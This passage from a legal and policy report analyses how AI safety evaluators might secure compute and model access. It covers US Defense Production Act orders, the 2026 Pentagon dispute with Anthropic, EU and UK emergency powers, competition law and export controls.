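To finish within 30 days, the evaluator would have to make up for the wait with more chips:

| Type of order | Longest wait for an answer | Days left out of 30 | Chips needed for 64,512 GPU-hours |
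|---|---|---|---|
| DO | 15 working days (21 days) | 9 | 299 |
| DX | 10 working days (14 days) | 16 | 168 |
| Emergency order, imminent hazard | 12 hours | 29.5 | 92 |

Each row has the same total GPU-hours, so the price would be the same, but an order for 299 chips would probably displace more customers. The emergency procedure is much more useful to an evaluator. It covers accidents and deliberate human acts as well as natural disasters, but Homeland Security would have to treat the model as an imminent hazard before anyone had tested it. If the provider accepted the order and then fell behind, it would have to tell the evaluator immediately and give a new date. The evaluator could ask Commerce to step in.

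### Allocating chips in a shortage

A rated order must be for a specific study with a specific date, so the government can't use one to hold chips for evaluations that nobody has planned yet. To do that, it must use its separate power to allocate scarce goods and services. The eCFR's *Allocation Actions* (2026) sets out the conditions for using that power.

Commerce can use this power only if rated orders can't meet defence needs, or if using them would severely disrupt the economy for a prolonged period. It must first write a plan that identifies the goods and companies involved, the share of each company's capacity it wants, and the order's start and end dates. The plan must also estimate the effect on ordinary customers and propose any steps to soften it.

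The government can issue three types of order. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for rated orders that haven't arrived yet. A directive requires it to do something, such as move chips from one use to another, or to stop doing something. An allotment limits how much of something may go to a particular use.

Evaluators would benefit most from a set-aside. If ten cloud companies each reserved 64 chips for a year, evaluators could run about 80 studies the size of case B, one after another on each company's chips. No one could use the reserved chips until the companies received rated orders. The rules on set-asides don't provide for payment while the chips sit idle, so each company could lose up to $1.5 million a year if no evaluator needed them.

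The government must spread the burden fairly across suppliers, and it cannot require any company to give up a disproportionate share of its civilian market. These limits would make it hard for an administration to use a set-aside to punish a single cloud company it disliked.

The government must meet a further condition to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The commerce secretary must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without causing appreciable hardship. The president must approve the finding. The regulation applies this condition only to general distribution, although the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes it as a condition on all of Title I. Reserving 640 chips for evaluators would hardly control the market.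 The condition also refers to materials, which would include chips, while cloud computing is a service.

The government has rarely allocated goods since the Cold War. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in April 2020 to keep masks and gloves in the country when hospitals were running out. An official who wanted to allocate computing power for AI evaluations would need evidence of a comparable shortage. A rated order would usually be enough, because 64 chips are such a small share of the market.

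### The threat against Anthropic

In February 2026, the Pentagon came close to testing the Act's limits on an AI developer. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading developer to put its models on classified government networks. It refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded permission for all lawful uses, though it said it had no interest in those two.

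Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on Friday, February 27 to agree. The Associated Press reported that defence officials had threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to get broader use of Claude without the company's consent, or to declare the company a supply-chain risk. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was essential to national defence and the second that it was a danger. By Thursday the Pentagon's spokesman was threatening only to end the partnership and declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

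The Pentagon carried out the second threat. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), Hegseth signed a formal decision on March 3 under a 2018 law on federal supply chain security. The Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. It also designated Anthropic a risk under a second law, which covers sabotage by an adversary.

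Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and got different results:

| Court and date | Law at issue | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Federal district court in California, August 27, 2026 | The law covering sabotage by an adversary | The court set the designation aside |
| Federal appeals court in Washington, September 25, 2026 | The 2018 supply-chain law | The court upheld the designation by two votes to one |

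The California court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court issued a permanent injunction, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026).

The Washington court read the 2018 law more broadly, holding that Anthropic "manipulated" its product by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but thought the case depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ruling doesn't ban Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

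Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that by mid-November Anthropic had challenged the Washington ruling, but the designation remained in force. Neither court ruled on the Defense Production Act, because the Pentagon never invoked it against Anthropic.

The designation could complicate evaluations. As written, the order would bar an evaluator with a Pentagon contract from using Claude on that contract, even to grade another model's transcripts. Testing Claude itself might need an exception. A rated contract from Homeland Security or the Energy Department would avoid the problem.

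### Priority for an existing product

The government ordinarily uses the Act to make a company fill one customer's order before another's for something it already sells. The Pentagon's threat went further, because it might have required Anthropic to remove safety limits from its model or ethical restrictions from its contract. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told the Associated Press that either would be "without precedent under the history of the DPA". He said the government had never used the Act to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe or to dictate its terms of service. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected a court case if neither side backed down.

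An evaluator of a closed model might want either kind of thing, and its legal position would change accordingly:

| What the evaluator wants | Does the developer already supply it? | Probable strength of a rated order |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion tokens from a model on general sale | Yes | Strong, if the usage rules allow the test |
| 3.3 billion tokens a day | Perhaps, to its largest customers | Fairly strong if other customers get that speed |
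| A version with fewer safeguards | Sometimes, to approved security teams | Moderate, if the evaluator passes the same checks |
| A model that only the developer's staff have used | No | Weak, since the developer may reject the order |
| A copy of a closed model's weights | Not usually | Weak |
| A version retrained so that it doesn't refuse | No | Very weak, and without precedent |

Case A mostly falls within the first two rows, so a rated order might well secure its tokens for a model on general sale. An order would be least useful before a model's release, when evaluators may most want to test it. Once a developer has sold use of a model to selected partners, it can no longer claim that the model is only for its own use. It must then accept rated orders, but only up to the largest quantity, or share of its output, that it has sold in the past two years. A developer that had sold a few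 partners a small number of tokens could therefore refuse a test that needed 100 billion.

Commerce could try to overrule a developer that rejected any of the orders in the table. The further down the table an order is, the more the government would have to argue that Congress meant to let it redesign products as well as decide which deliveries come first. Evaluators have good reason to avoid that argument, because a government that could order a version of Claude without refusals for a safety test could order the same version for surveillance.

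### Presidential power and private investment

In *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents now use a law Congress wrote to prepare industry for war as a general tool for intervening in the economy. Grabow says administrations of both parties have used it to subsidise favoured industries under an ever-broader definition of national defence. Subsidies fall under a different part of the Act, Title III, but the same definition governs rated orders. If one president stretches that definition to cover AI evaluations, a later president could stretch it to cover a political ally's start-up.

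Biden's 2023 executive order on AI is an example of this flexibility. It used the Act's information-gathering power to require developers of very large models, mainly those that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. It did not provide evaluators with tokens or GPU-hours. Critics objected that Congress had never intended the Act to be used to regulate AI. President Trump repealed the order in January 2025, on the first day of his second term.

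The information power could still help evaluators tell a refusal from a real shortage. If Commerce required large cloud providers to report how many chips were idle and which orders they had turned down, it could check whether a provider told an evaluator it had no capacity and then rented 64 chips to someone else the next day.

In 1953 Congress let four of the Act's seven original parts expire, including the power to requisition property, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. The government therefore can't use the Act to seize a data centre. The DPA Modernization Act, a bill that the House Financial Services Committee approved by 41 votes to none in April 2026, would restrict Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Routine AI evaluations would then no longer qualify, although a president could still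 declare a national emergency over a dangerous model.

The Constitution imposes other limits. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War because Congress hadn't authorised it. A rated order for cloud servers is much easier to defend, since the Act provides for that kind of order. An order to retrain a model could resemble Truman's seizure if the Act doesn't cover it. Courts have also become wary of agencies that claim sweeping economic powers under old laws. They are unlikely to object to an order for 64 chips on those grounds, but they might object to a permanent duty on every cloud company to serve evaluators.

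A developer might also argue that its model's refusals express the developer's own values, so an order to remove the refusals would violate its freedom of speech. That argument has little force against an evaluator that only wants to buy tokens and record the model's outputs. Suppliers could seek compensation under the Fifth Amendment if the government took their property without paying. Rated orders reduce this risk because the buyer pays the usual price, but a set-aside that left chips idle for months would invite a claim.

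Compulsion could also discourage investment in new data centres. Lenders want customers who are sure to pay for five years, and a customer will pay less for a booking that the government can interrupt. If many agencies issued rated orders for AI chips, that uncertainty could be costly. Evaluators would add very little to the cost, because their studies are tiny compared with the contracts that developers sign. Aircraft and electronics companies have worked under rated orders for decades and still find investors, but most of them have the Pentagon as a large and reliable customer, and a cloud start-up may not have one like it.

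The Act is better suited to emergencies than to regular evaluations. *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* (Schadlow, 2025), a memo for the conservative Hudson Institute, finds that the Act has filled gaps in particular crises but has had mixed results in making lasting improvements to the defence industry. A government that knows it will test several models a year would do better to reserve chips by contract and use the Act only if the supplier fails to deliver.

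### Are the powers in force?

Title I appears to be in force in the first days of December 2026, but only just. Congress has always given the Act an expiry date, and it has recently extended the Act for months at a time:

| Period | Status of the main powers |
|---|---|
| October to November 2025 | Lapsed |
| November 2025 to January 30, 2026 | In force under a temporary extension |
| To September 30, 2026 | In force under the annual defence policy act |
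| To December 11, 2026 | In force under a stopgap spending law, if it kept the extension in the Senate's draft |

The condition in the last row comes from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), an August draft that moved the Act's expiry from September 30 to December 11. The president signed the stopgap law on September 2. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) lists several other extensions from the draft among the law's provisions but doesn't mention the Defense Production Act. It would be surprising if Congress had dropped that extension while keeping the others.

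As of December 3, Congress had not agreed on what would happen after December 11, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026). The White House had suggested another stopgap to March 31, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*, and the senior Democrat on the House spending committee preferred one to February. Either stopgap could extend the Act, as could the annual defence policy bill, which did so last year. The DPA Modernization Act would extend the powers until September 2031, but it had no companion bill in the Senate in August. A stopgap could keep the government open without extending the Act, so avoiding a shutdown wouldn't necessarily prevent a lapse.

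During a lapse, agencies can't award new rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* argues that they can probably still place rated orders under an indefinite-quantity contract that was already rated, because the Act preserves obligations from before it expired. A department that wanted to protect case B could therefore sign a rated indefinite-quantity contract with a cloud provider by December 11 and order the chips later.

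Some parts of the Act have no expiry date, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) notes. They include suppliers' protection from claims by displaced customers, and the power to arrange voluntary agreements between companies with some protection from competition law. President Trump used the power to arrange agreements in 2026 to bring weapons makers together over munitions shortages, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. Cloud companies could make a similar agreement to share responsibility for reserving chips for evaluators. It would survive even if the Act's temporary provisions lapsed, but any company could decline to join.

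## Compelling suppliers in Europe and through competition law

Neither the EU nor the UK has an everyday equivalent of the American rated order. Both have laws that can put some orders ahead of others, but only in a crisis. Competition law applies all the time, but it protects competition between businesses, and most evaluators don't compete with their suppliers. Lawmakers could also require cloud companies to serve every customer, as they did with railways and telephone networks.

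### Priority orders under the EU Chips Act

The EU's Chips Act of 2023 comes closest to the American system. It lets the European Commission require certain chip factories to accept an order and fill it before any other, at a "fair and reasonable price".

It can do this only during a "semiconductor crisis", a shortage so severe that critical sectors such as energy, health and defence can't get or repair essential products. The Commission needs "concrete and reliable evidence" before it can ask EU governments to declare a crisis. They decide by weighted majority vote, and each declaration lasts up to 12 months. The GPU shortage of 2026 probably wouldn't have qualified, because it made GPUs more expensive to rent and left start-ups without chips but didn't stop hospitals or power stations from running.

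Even in a crisis, few evaluators could benefit. The buyer must belong to a critical sector or supply one, and must have tried to protect itself against the shortage. Public administration is a listed sector, so a state testing institute in an EU country might qualify. A university group or a non-profit would have a harder time qualifying.

A bigger obstacle is the limited set of factories the power covers. It applies to those with a special legal status, which brings benefits such as help with permits, and to companies that accepted the duty in return for public money. In a June 2026 evaluation of the act, the European Commission names four projects with the status, run by ams OSRAM, Infineon, STMicroelectronics and the European Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. None of them makes AI chips like the H100. The Commission describes priority orders as "not yet ready for deployment", because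 the factories concerned will open only from 2028 and it hasn't yet adopted the detailed rules. EU governments have also never declared a semiconductor crisis.

The act also covers goods but not services. A cloud provider that rents out H100s doesn't make chips, so the Commission can't send it a priority order. Freshfields' *When Chips Run Short* (2026) notes that the list of critical sectors mirrors an earlier EU directive, which counts cloud providers as digital infrastructure. In a crisis, a cloud company might therefore be able to ask for priority in buying chips, but an evaluator would have no right to priority in renting them.

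The penalties, at least, are serious. A factory that disobeys can owe up to 1.5% of its daily turnover for each working day of delay, which is about €411,000 a day for a company with yearly sales of €10 billion. The maximum fine for ignoring an American rated order is $10,000 in total.

A priority order would not meet the need in case B, which is for 64 chips already running in a data centre. At best it would produce new chips, after a vote by governments, a hearing for the manufacturer and months of production.

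In June 2026 the Commission proposed a replacement, known as Chips Act 2.0, which the EU's institutions aim to adopt by mid-2027. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would extend priority orders beyond factories to other parts of the chip industry, including equipment, packaging and some design work. It would leave out cloud services and keep the same definition of a crisis. The Commission acknowledges that the EU depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced chips, including AI chips. It hopes to support a European factory that could make them, with pilot production between 2030 and 2033. Until then, no suitable factory would be available to fill a European priority order for AI chips.

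### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

National governments have their own emergency laws. In October 2025 the Netherlands announced that it had invoked one, the Goods Availability Act of 1952, against Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company based in Nijmegen that makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. Euronews (2025) reported that officials wanted to make sure the company's products would remain available in an emergency.

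The ministry took the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions while ordinary production went on, but it didn't require the company to supply anyone. Nexperia needed approval to move parts of its business, dismiss executives or make major strategic decisions, according to *Dutch government lifts emergency controls on Nexperia* (Saha, 2025). The government suspended the order in November after talks with China.

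The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) describes the law as an exceptional measure aimed at production in individual companies. That wording suits a factory much better than a cloud provider. A Dutch minister might conceivably use the act to stop a company from shipping a warehouse of GPUs abroad, but keeping the chips in the country wouldn't give an evaluator access to them, for example to 64 GPUs for six weeks.

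The episode also showed that the EU's own system is slow. The Commission had to quickly determine whether critical sectors were in danger, and coordinating all 27 member states would have taken too long, so it set up a small task force with experts from eight of them to collect the evidence.

### Requests that companies can refuse

The EU's Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, a response to the border closures and shortages of the Covid-19 pandemic, has applied since May 2026. It covers many more products than the Chips Act, and it also covers services. When a crisis severely disrupts trade or movement between member states, EU governments can declare an emergency for up to six months at a time. They can then list the goods and services that matter for the response.

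Under the text on EUR-Lex, the Commission may send a company a "priority-rated request" if there is a severe and persistent shortage of a listed product and nothing else in the act would solve it. The most important difference from an American rated order is that the company can refuse, and the Commission must tell it so in the request.

A company that agrees to serve a priority customer is bound by its promise, and its other customers can't sue it for the resulting delays. The price must take account of what the company gives up by serving the priority customer. If another buyer were offering triple the usual rate for the same machines, the supplier could argue for a price well above the usual rate. A supplier that breaks its promise deliberately or through gross negligence can be fined up to €100,000, about a third of what it could gain by giving case B's chips to the buyer offering triple.

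Requests apply only to goods, and the act excludes semiconductors. An evaluator might argue that a complete server still qualifies because it is a different product from the chips inside it, but rented time on the server is a service. For services, the Commission can recommend that governments expand capacity or share what they have. It can also buy on behalf of two or more governments that ask it to. Joint buying might get a better price for a large block of cloud time, but case B would get nothing if the supplier refused to sell.

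EU governments don't appear to have declared an emergency under the act so far.

### Emergency regulations in the UK

British ministers have a far stronger power under Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, and it does cover cloud services. Emergency regulations made under it can do almost anything an act of Parliament could. They can authorise the requisition of property, with or without compensation, and make it a crime to disobey an official's direction. A minister could order a cloud provider to hand over 64 chips in a British data centre, or to run them for AISI.

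An emergency must first have happened, be happening or be about to happen. It can be a threat of serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or a threat to national security from war or terrorism. Damage to welfare includes loss of life and disruption to energy supplies, communications or health services. An evaluator's failure to find chips isn't an emergency, but an open-weight model that attackers were about to use against the electricity grid could be. Even then, ministers would need some evidence of the danger before the evaluator had tested the model.

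The regulations must also be necessary, urgent and proportionate. A minister would struggle to show that requisitioning a private company's chips was necessary, because AISI could in principle finish case B in about 12 hours on Isambard-AI, a public UK computer, if officials cleared other users off it.

If the conditions were met, this would be the quickest power to use in Europe. The monarch normally makes the regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if waiting would cause serious delay. The regulations lapse seven days after the government puts them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and they lapse after 30 days even if approved. Case B takes 42 days, so the government would have to make new regulations partway through or take 90 chips instead of 64 to finish within 30 days.

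The power is less useful for case A. Ministers could give orders to a developer's British office, but would have trouble enforcing them if the model ran on servers in another country.

The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act (2004) Post-Implementation Review* calls these powers a last resort for the most serious emergencies. No government is known to have used them, even during the pandemic, when ministers relied on public health law and a new act of Parliament.

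| Power | Covers cloud services? | Can the supplier refuse? | Used so far? | Would it deliver case B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Chips Act | No | Only if it can't fill the order or would suffer severe hardship | No | No |
| Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act | Only through recommendations and joint buying | Yes | Apparently not | Only with a willing supplier |
| Dutch Goods Availability Act | Probably not | No | Yes, at Nexperia in 2025 | No |
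| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Yes | No | Not known to have been | Yes, in a grave emergency |

### When a dominant company must deal with others in Europe

Competition law applies even without an emergency. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids a company from abusing a dominant market position, and refusing to supply can be an abuse. British law has a very similar rule.

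The leading case was brought by Oscar Bronner, who published an Austrian daily with 3.6% of the country's newspaper circulation. His much larger rival, Mediaprint, ran the only nationwide home-delivery service and wouldn't carry his paper. In 1998 the EU's Court of Justice set a demanding test. Bronner would have to show that the refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from him in the newspaper market, that Mediaprint had no objective justification, and that the service was indispensable because nothing could replace it.

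Bronner could still sell his paper by post and in shops, so Mediaprint's home-delivery service wasn't indispensable. He would have had to show that a second delivery network would be uneconomic even for a newspaper as large as Mediaprint's, not just for his own smaller one. A small evaluator that can't afford its own data centre is in much the same position.

The two test cases run into different parts of the test:

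| What the evaluator must show | Case A: tokens from a closed model | Case B: 64 chips |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier dominates a market | Possible, if use of one model counts as a market | Difficult, since many companies rent out chips |
| Nothing can replace the supply | Yes, because only the developer controls the weights | No, because the evaluator can rent elsewhere, buy chips or use a public computer |
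| The refusal would eliminate competition from the evaluator | Difficult, because the evaluator sells no rival model | Difficult, because the evaluator rents out no chips |
| The supplier has no good reason to refuse | Disputed, if the developer fears misuse | Doubtful, if the provider really is full |

A court could treat one company's product as a market of its own. In 1979 the Court of Justice accepted that Hugin, a Swedish maker of cash registers, dominated the market for its own spare parts, even though it sold only a small share of all cash registers. Independent repairers had nowhere else to get the parts, just as an evaluator of Claude can't do its work with GPT-6. But the repair firm that Hugin had cut off competed with Hugin's own repair service. (Hugin still won, because the dispute did not affect trade between member states.)

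In 2025 the Court of Justice made the test much easier to meet for digital platforms. The Italian energy company Enel X had asked Google in 2018 to make an app for finding and booking charging points work with Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's dashboard. Google refused, and Italy's competition authority fined it about €102 million in 2021. The court held that a platform need not be indispensable if the dominant company built it for others to use and not only for itself. It was enough that access would make the app more attractive to drivers and that the refusal could hold back competition.

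Cloud services and paid access to AI models are also built for others to use, so an evaluator could probably rely on this ruling. It would no longer matter that case B's chips were available elsewhere, at least if the provider was dominant. Under the ruling, a dominant company whose service isn't ready may also have to adapt its platform within a reasonable time, and can charge a fair price for the work, unless the change is technically impossible or would endanger the platform's security. A developer would surely call a jailbreak test a danger to security. An evaluator that kept its hacking test on an isolated network would have a good answer to that objection.

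### Why an evaluator fits these rules badly

A refusal must still harm competition to be unlawful. Enel X's app competed with Google Maps for drivers looking for a charging point. METR doesn't compete with Anthropic when it tests Claude, and if Anthropic refused to serve it, the number of companies selling AI models would stay the same. The public might learn less about a dangerous model, but competition law isn't designed to prevent that kind of harm.

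An evaluator could argue that a refusal harms consumers indirectly, because buyers who can't compare the safety of two models will choose on price and speed, leaving developers with less reason to compete on safety. This argument has some legal basis, since Article 102 forbids limiting technical development to consumers' disadvantage. However, no European court appears to have accepted it for safety testing, and an evaluator would need evidence that buyers change models because of evaluations.

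Commercial auditors have a better case than AISI or a university, which don't compete for clients. If a developer sold its own testing service and cut off an independent auditor that offered the same thing, it would be cutting off a competitor. A dominant developer might also give one auditing firm plenty of tokens and a more critical firm very few. Article 102 specifically mentions treating equivalent customers differently in a way that puts some at a competitive disadvantage.

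Existing customers have some protection too. In the 1970s United Brands, which sold Chiquita bananas, stopped supplying a Danish distributor that had helped to advertise a rival's fruit. The Court of Justice ruled in 1978 that a dominant company can't cut off a long-standing customer who follows normal commercial practice and whose orders are not out of the ordinary. An evaluator that lost its account after publishing a critical report would be in a similar position. But the distributor resold bananas, so its exclusion affected competition in a way that a researcher's might not. A developer might well also argue that 100 billion tokens of attempted hacking is out of the ordinary.

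### The narrower American rule

American law starts from a company's freedom to refuse customers and allows fewer exceptions than European law does. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a law firm bought telephone service from AT&T, which relied on Verizon's local network. The firm complained that Verizon filled rivals' orders late or badly to drive away their customers. A federal statute required Verizon to share its network, but the Supreme Court held that failing to help rivals enough did not by itself break competition law. The court also said it had never recognised the doctrine that a monopolist must share an "essential facility".

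It left room for cases like *Aspen Skiing* (1985), though it placed that case near the outer limit of the law. The owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains had ended a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth after years of selling it. It wouldn't even sell the smaller company lift tickets at full retail price. Giving up these profitable sales suggested that it wanted to damage a rival.

An evaluator whose supplier suddenly refused its business could point to the same pattern. It would still have to prove monopoly power and harm to competition. And a cloud provider that sold the chips to someone else at a higher price would have given up no profit.

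Competition law is much stricter when suppliers act together. In *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale* (1959), a small San Francisco appliance shop accused a neighbouring department store of persuading manufacturers not to sell to it. The Supreme Court held that such a boycott could be illegal even if the victim was a single shop so small that its disappearance made little difference to the economy. Later decisions narrowed the rule, but an agreement among developers to blacklist an evaluator would still be legally risky in the United States and Europe. This may be the most useful protection competition law gives evaluators, though it doesn't help against a company that refuses by itself.

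None of this is quick. Enel X made its request in 2018, Italy's authority decided the case in 2021, and the Court of Justice ruled in 2025. The Commission can order a company to change its behaviour while an investigation continues, but it rarely does so. It issued such an order against the chip maker Broadcom in 2019, about four months after opening the case. National courts can act faster if the evidence is very clear, but an evaluator with a 30-day review could hardly count on that. Case B would probably be out of date before a competition authority had assessed the complaint.

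### Inquiries into the cloud market

Regulators can also set rules for a powerful company without waiting for it to break the law. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) studied cloud services from October 2023 to July 2025. Its *Cloud services market investigation* recommended that the CMA consider giving Microsoft and Amazon Web Services "strategic market status". A company with this status has to follow conduct requirements written specifically for it.

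The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 is potentially the most useful tool in competition law for evaluators, because it can protect customers directly. It lets the CMA require a designated company to trade on fair and reasonable terms and forbid it to discriminate against particular users. The CMA could conceivably tell Amazon not to suspend an approved evaluator without an independent review. The CMA would have to show that this requirement was proportionate. If Amazon broke it, the company could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

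The CMA was mainly concerned with customers who wanted to change providers. Travers Smith's *Cloud services* (2025) gives easier switching as an example of what the CMA might impose, and cites the CMA's estimate that customers could save more than £400 million a year if competition worked better.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority did not open the cloud investigations. On March 31, 2026, it chose to investigate Microsoft's business software instead, which Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* calls a surprise. Amazon and Microsoft offered to lower the fees they charge customers for moving data out and to make their services work better with other companies' services, according to Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments*. Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches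 Microsoft investigation* notes that the commitments are not binding.

Lower exit fees would help an evaluator that keeps copies of its test files with two suppliers, because it could move its transcripts cheaply if one cut it off. But they wouldn't oblige the other supplier to have 64 chips free. Even if the CMA changed its mind now, an investigation could take nine months, and the CMA would then have to consult on each requirement. Any rules would apply only to the companies it had designated, and many evaluators rent from smaller ones.

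The EU has a comparable law, the Digital Markets Act, which puts special duties on large platforms called gatekeepers. In November 2025 the European Commission opened two investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers, and aimed to finish them within about 12 months. A third investigation, with a target of about 18 months, concerns whether the act's rules suit cloud services.

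That third investigation may matter more to evaluators. The act already requires gatekeepers to offer businesses fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access, but only to app stores, search engines and social networks. A cloud gatekeeper would have to make it easier for customers to leave but would not have to accept new ones. The Commission can extend some duties from one kind of platform to another. If it extended the access duty to the cloud, an evaluator could object to terms that were worse than other customers', but the supplier might still require every customer to rent 1,000 chips for a year.

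### The case for a duty to serve everyone

Railways and telephone companies have long been subject to a stricter rule. American law treats them as "common carriers", which must serve anyone who makes a reasonable request, at a reasonable price and without unjust discrimination. A railway can't refuse to carry a farmer's grain because the farmer has criticised the railway. Lawmakers could impose the same duty on cloud companies.

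The argument for giving large computing providers a duty to serve customers is that other businesses depend on them. A data centre costs billions, so most customers can't build their own, and a few large companies control much of the capacity. The main benefit for evaluators is that they wouldn't have to prove a provider's motive for refusing them. A provider that turned away an evaluator while renting similar chips to others would have to justify the difference, whatever its opinion of the evaluator's work. The duty would also protect a small, unpopular research group that no official panel had approved.

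A duty to supply computing power would work best if lawmakers set numerical requirements. British households, for instance, can request a broadband connection of at least 10 megabits a second, and the provider must normally supply it if the work costs no more than £3,400. A similar cloud rule could set a maximum waiting time and a minimum contract length short enough for a six-week study.

Without such details, equal treatment may help evaluators very little. A provider that demands a three-year contract from everyone doesn't discriminate against evaluators, but its terms would make case B a $4 million purchase. A duty to serve also doesn't create capacity. A common carrier can traditionally turn customers away when its vehicles are full, and in April 2026 many cloud providers had no spare capacity. Electricity companies often have to build enough capacity for everyone in their area. In return,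 regulators usually protect them from competition and let them recover the cost from customers, which few governments would want to do for Amazon.

The comparison with railways is arguably out of date, because a nineteenth-century farmer might have had only one line within reach, while a customer today can choose among dozens of cloud companies. The CMA found that Amazon and Microsoft each had roughly 30% to 40% of British spending on basic cloud services, a strong position but not a monopoly. If regulators also controlled prices, investors might build fewer data centres and make the shortage worse.

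American regulators would probably also need a new law. In January 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that the Federal Communications Commission couldn't impose common-carrier duties on internet providers, because existing law treats them as a different kind of service. Those duties would probably be even harder to apply to cloud data centres, which resemble telephone networks less than internet providers do.

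### Keeping out dangerous users

A duty to serve everyone would also cover customers who should be refused. For example, a criminal gang could demand GPUs to run an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. Amazon might have had to keep hosting Parler until a court found that Parler had broken the law, and Microsoft might have had to keep storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Many people who want more protection for evaluators would dislike both of these results.

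Other industries manage this problem by limiting the grounds for refusal. Banks in the EU must offer a basic account to any consumer who lives there legally. They can refuse if opening the account would break money-laundering rules, but they must answer within ten business days and normally give the reason in writing. Similar rules could let a cloud company refuse customers who hide their identity, are under sanctions or plan something illegal, but require it to explain any refusal by a fixed deadline.

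Danger alone may not justify refusing a customer. In 2009 Union Pacific, an American railway, argued that it shouldn't have to quote prices for carrying chlorine over long distances to certain cities, because a leak could kill many people. The federal railway regulator ruled that it had to quote the prices and carry the gas. The shipper had to follow the safety rules for tank cars. An evaluator's attack code could be treated in much the same way, with the supplier required to run it and the evaluator required to follow safety rules for isolated networks.

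AI misuse is harder to detect than a tank of chlorine, though, and a developer that sees someone extracting instructions for making a weapon can't wait ten days for a hearing. It would need to be able to suspend the account immediately. An independent review would follow within a day or two, and the evaluator's data would be kept intact in the meantime.

A narrower duty would avoid most of these difficulties. Under a federal programme called Telecommunications Service Priority, American telephone companies must install and repair lines for approved users, such as hospitals and emergency services, ahead of other customers. The government checks the users, so the companies don't have to judge who deserves the service. A cloud version could give approved evaluators the next available chips for a limited period. Case B needs 64 chips, which is less than 0.1% of the total for a provider with 100,000.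 During a shortage, the provider could free that many by slightly delaying one larger customer.

The same duty could apply to developers that sell tokens to the public, with a daily minimum of 3.3 billion tokens for a test like case A. A duty to serve the public begins when a company starts selling, so it wouldn't cover a model that has no customers yet. To test a model before its release, an evaluator would still need the developer's consent or a specific power such as Article 92 of the AI Act.

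## When a foreign government blocks the supply

Even a power such as the one in Article 92 may fail if a supplier's own government forbids the supplier to comply. The leading American developers run their closed models mostly in American data centres, and the chip makers Nvidia, AMD and Intel are also American. If the European Commission demanded access to a model and the US government banned its export, the developer would have to break one of the two laws. The Commission could fine the developer heavily, but breaking American export controls can also put its managers in prison for up to 20 years, so it would probably obey the US government.

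The US government can stop a supplier from serving a foreign evaluator in several ways. Export controls can block a shipment of chips and, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026, the use of a model. Other rules limit who may use American chips remotely through a foreign data centre. Sanctions forbid companies to serve a named person or organisation. Officials can also make a request, which leaves no formal order for an evaluator to challenge in court. In June OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to GDN Online's *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 cleared for limited critical infrastructure use*.

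### The June export order

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released the same model in two forms. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to selected partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either one. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone.

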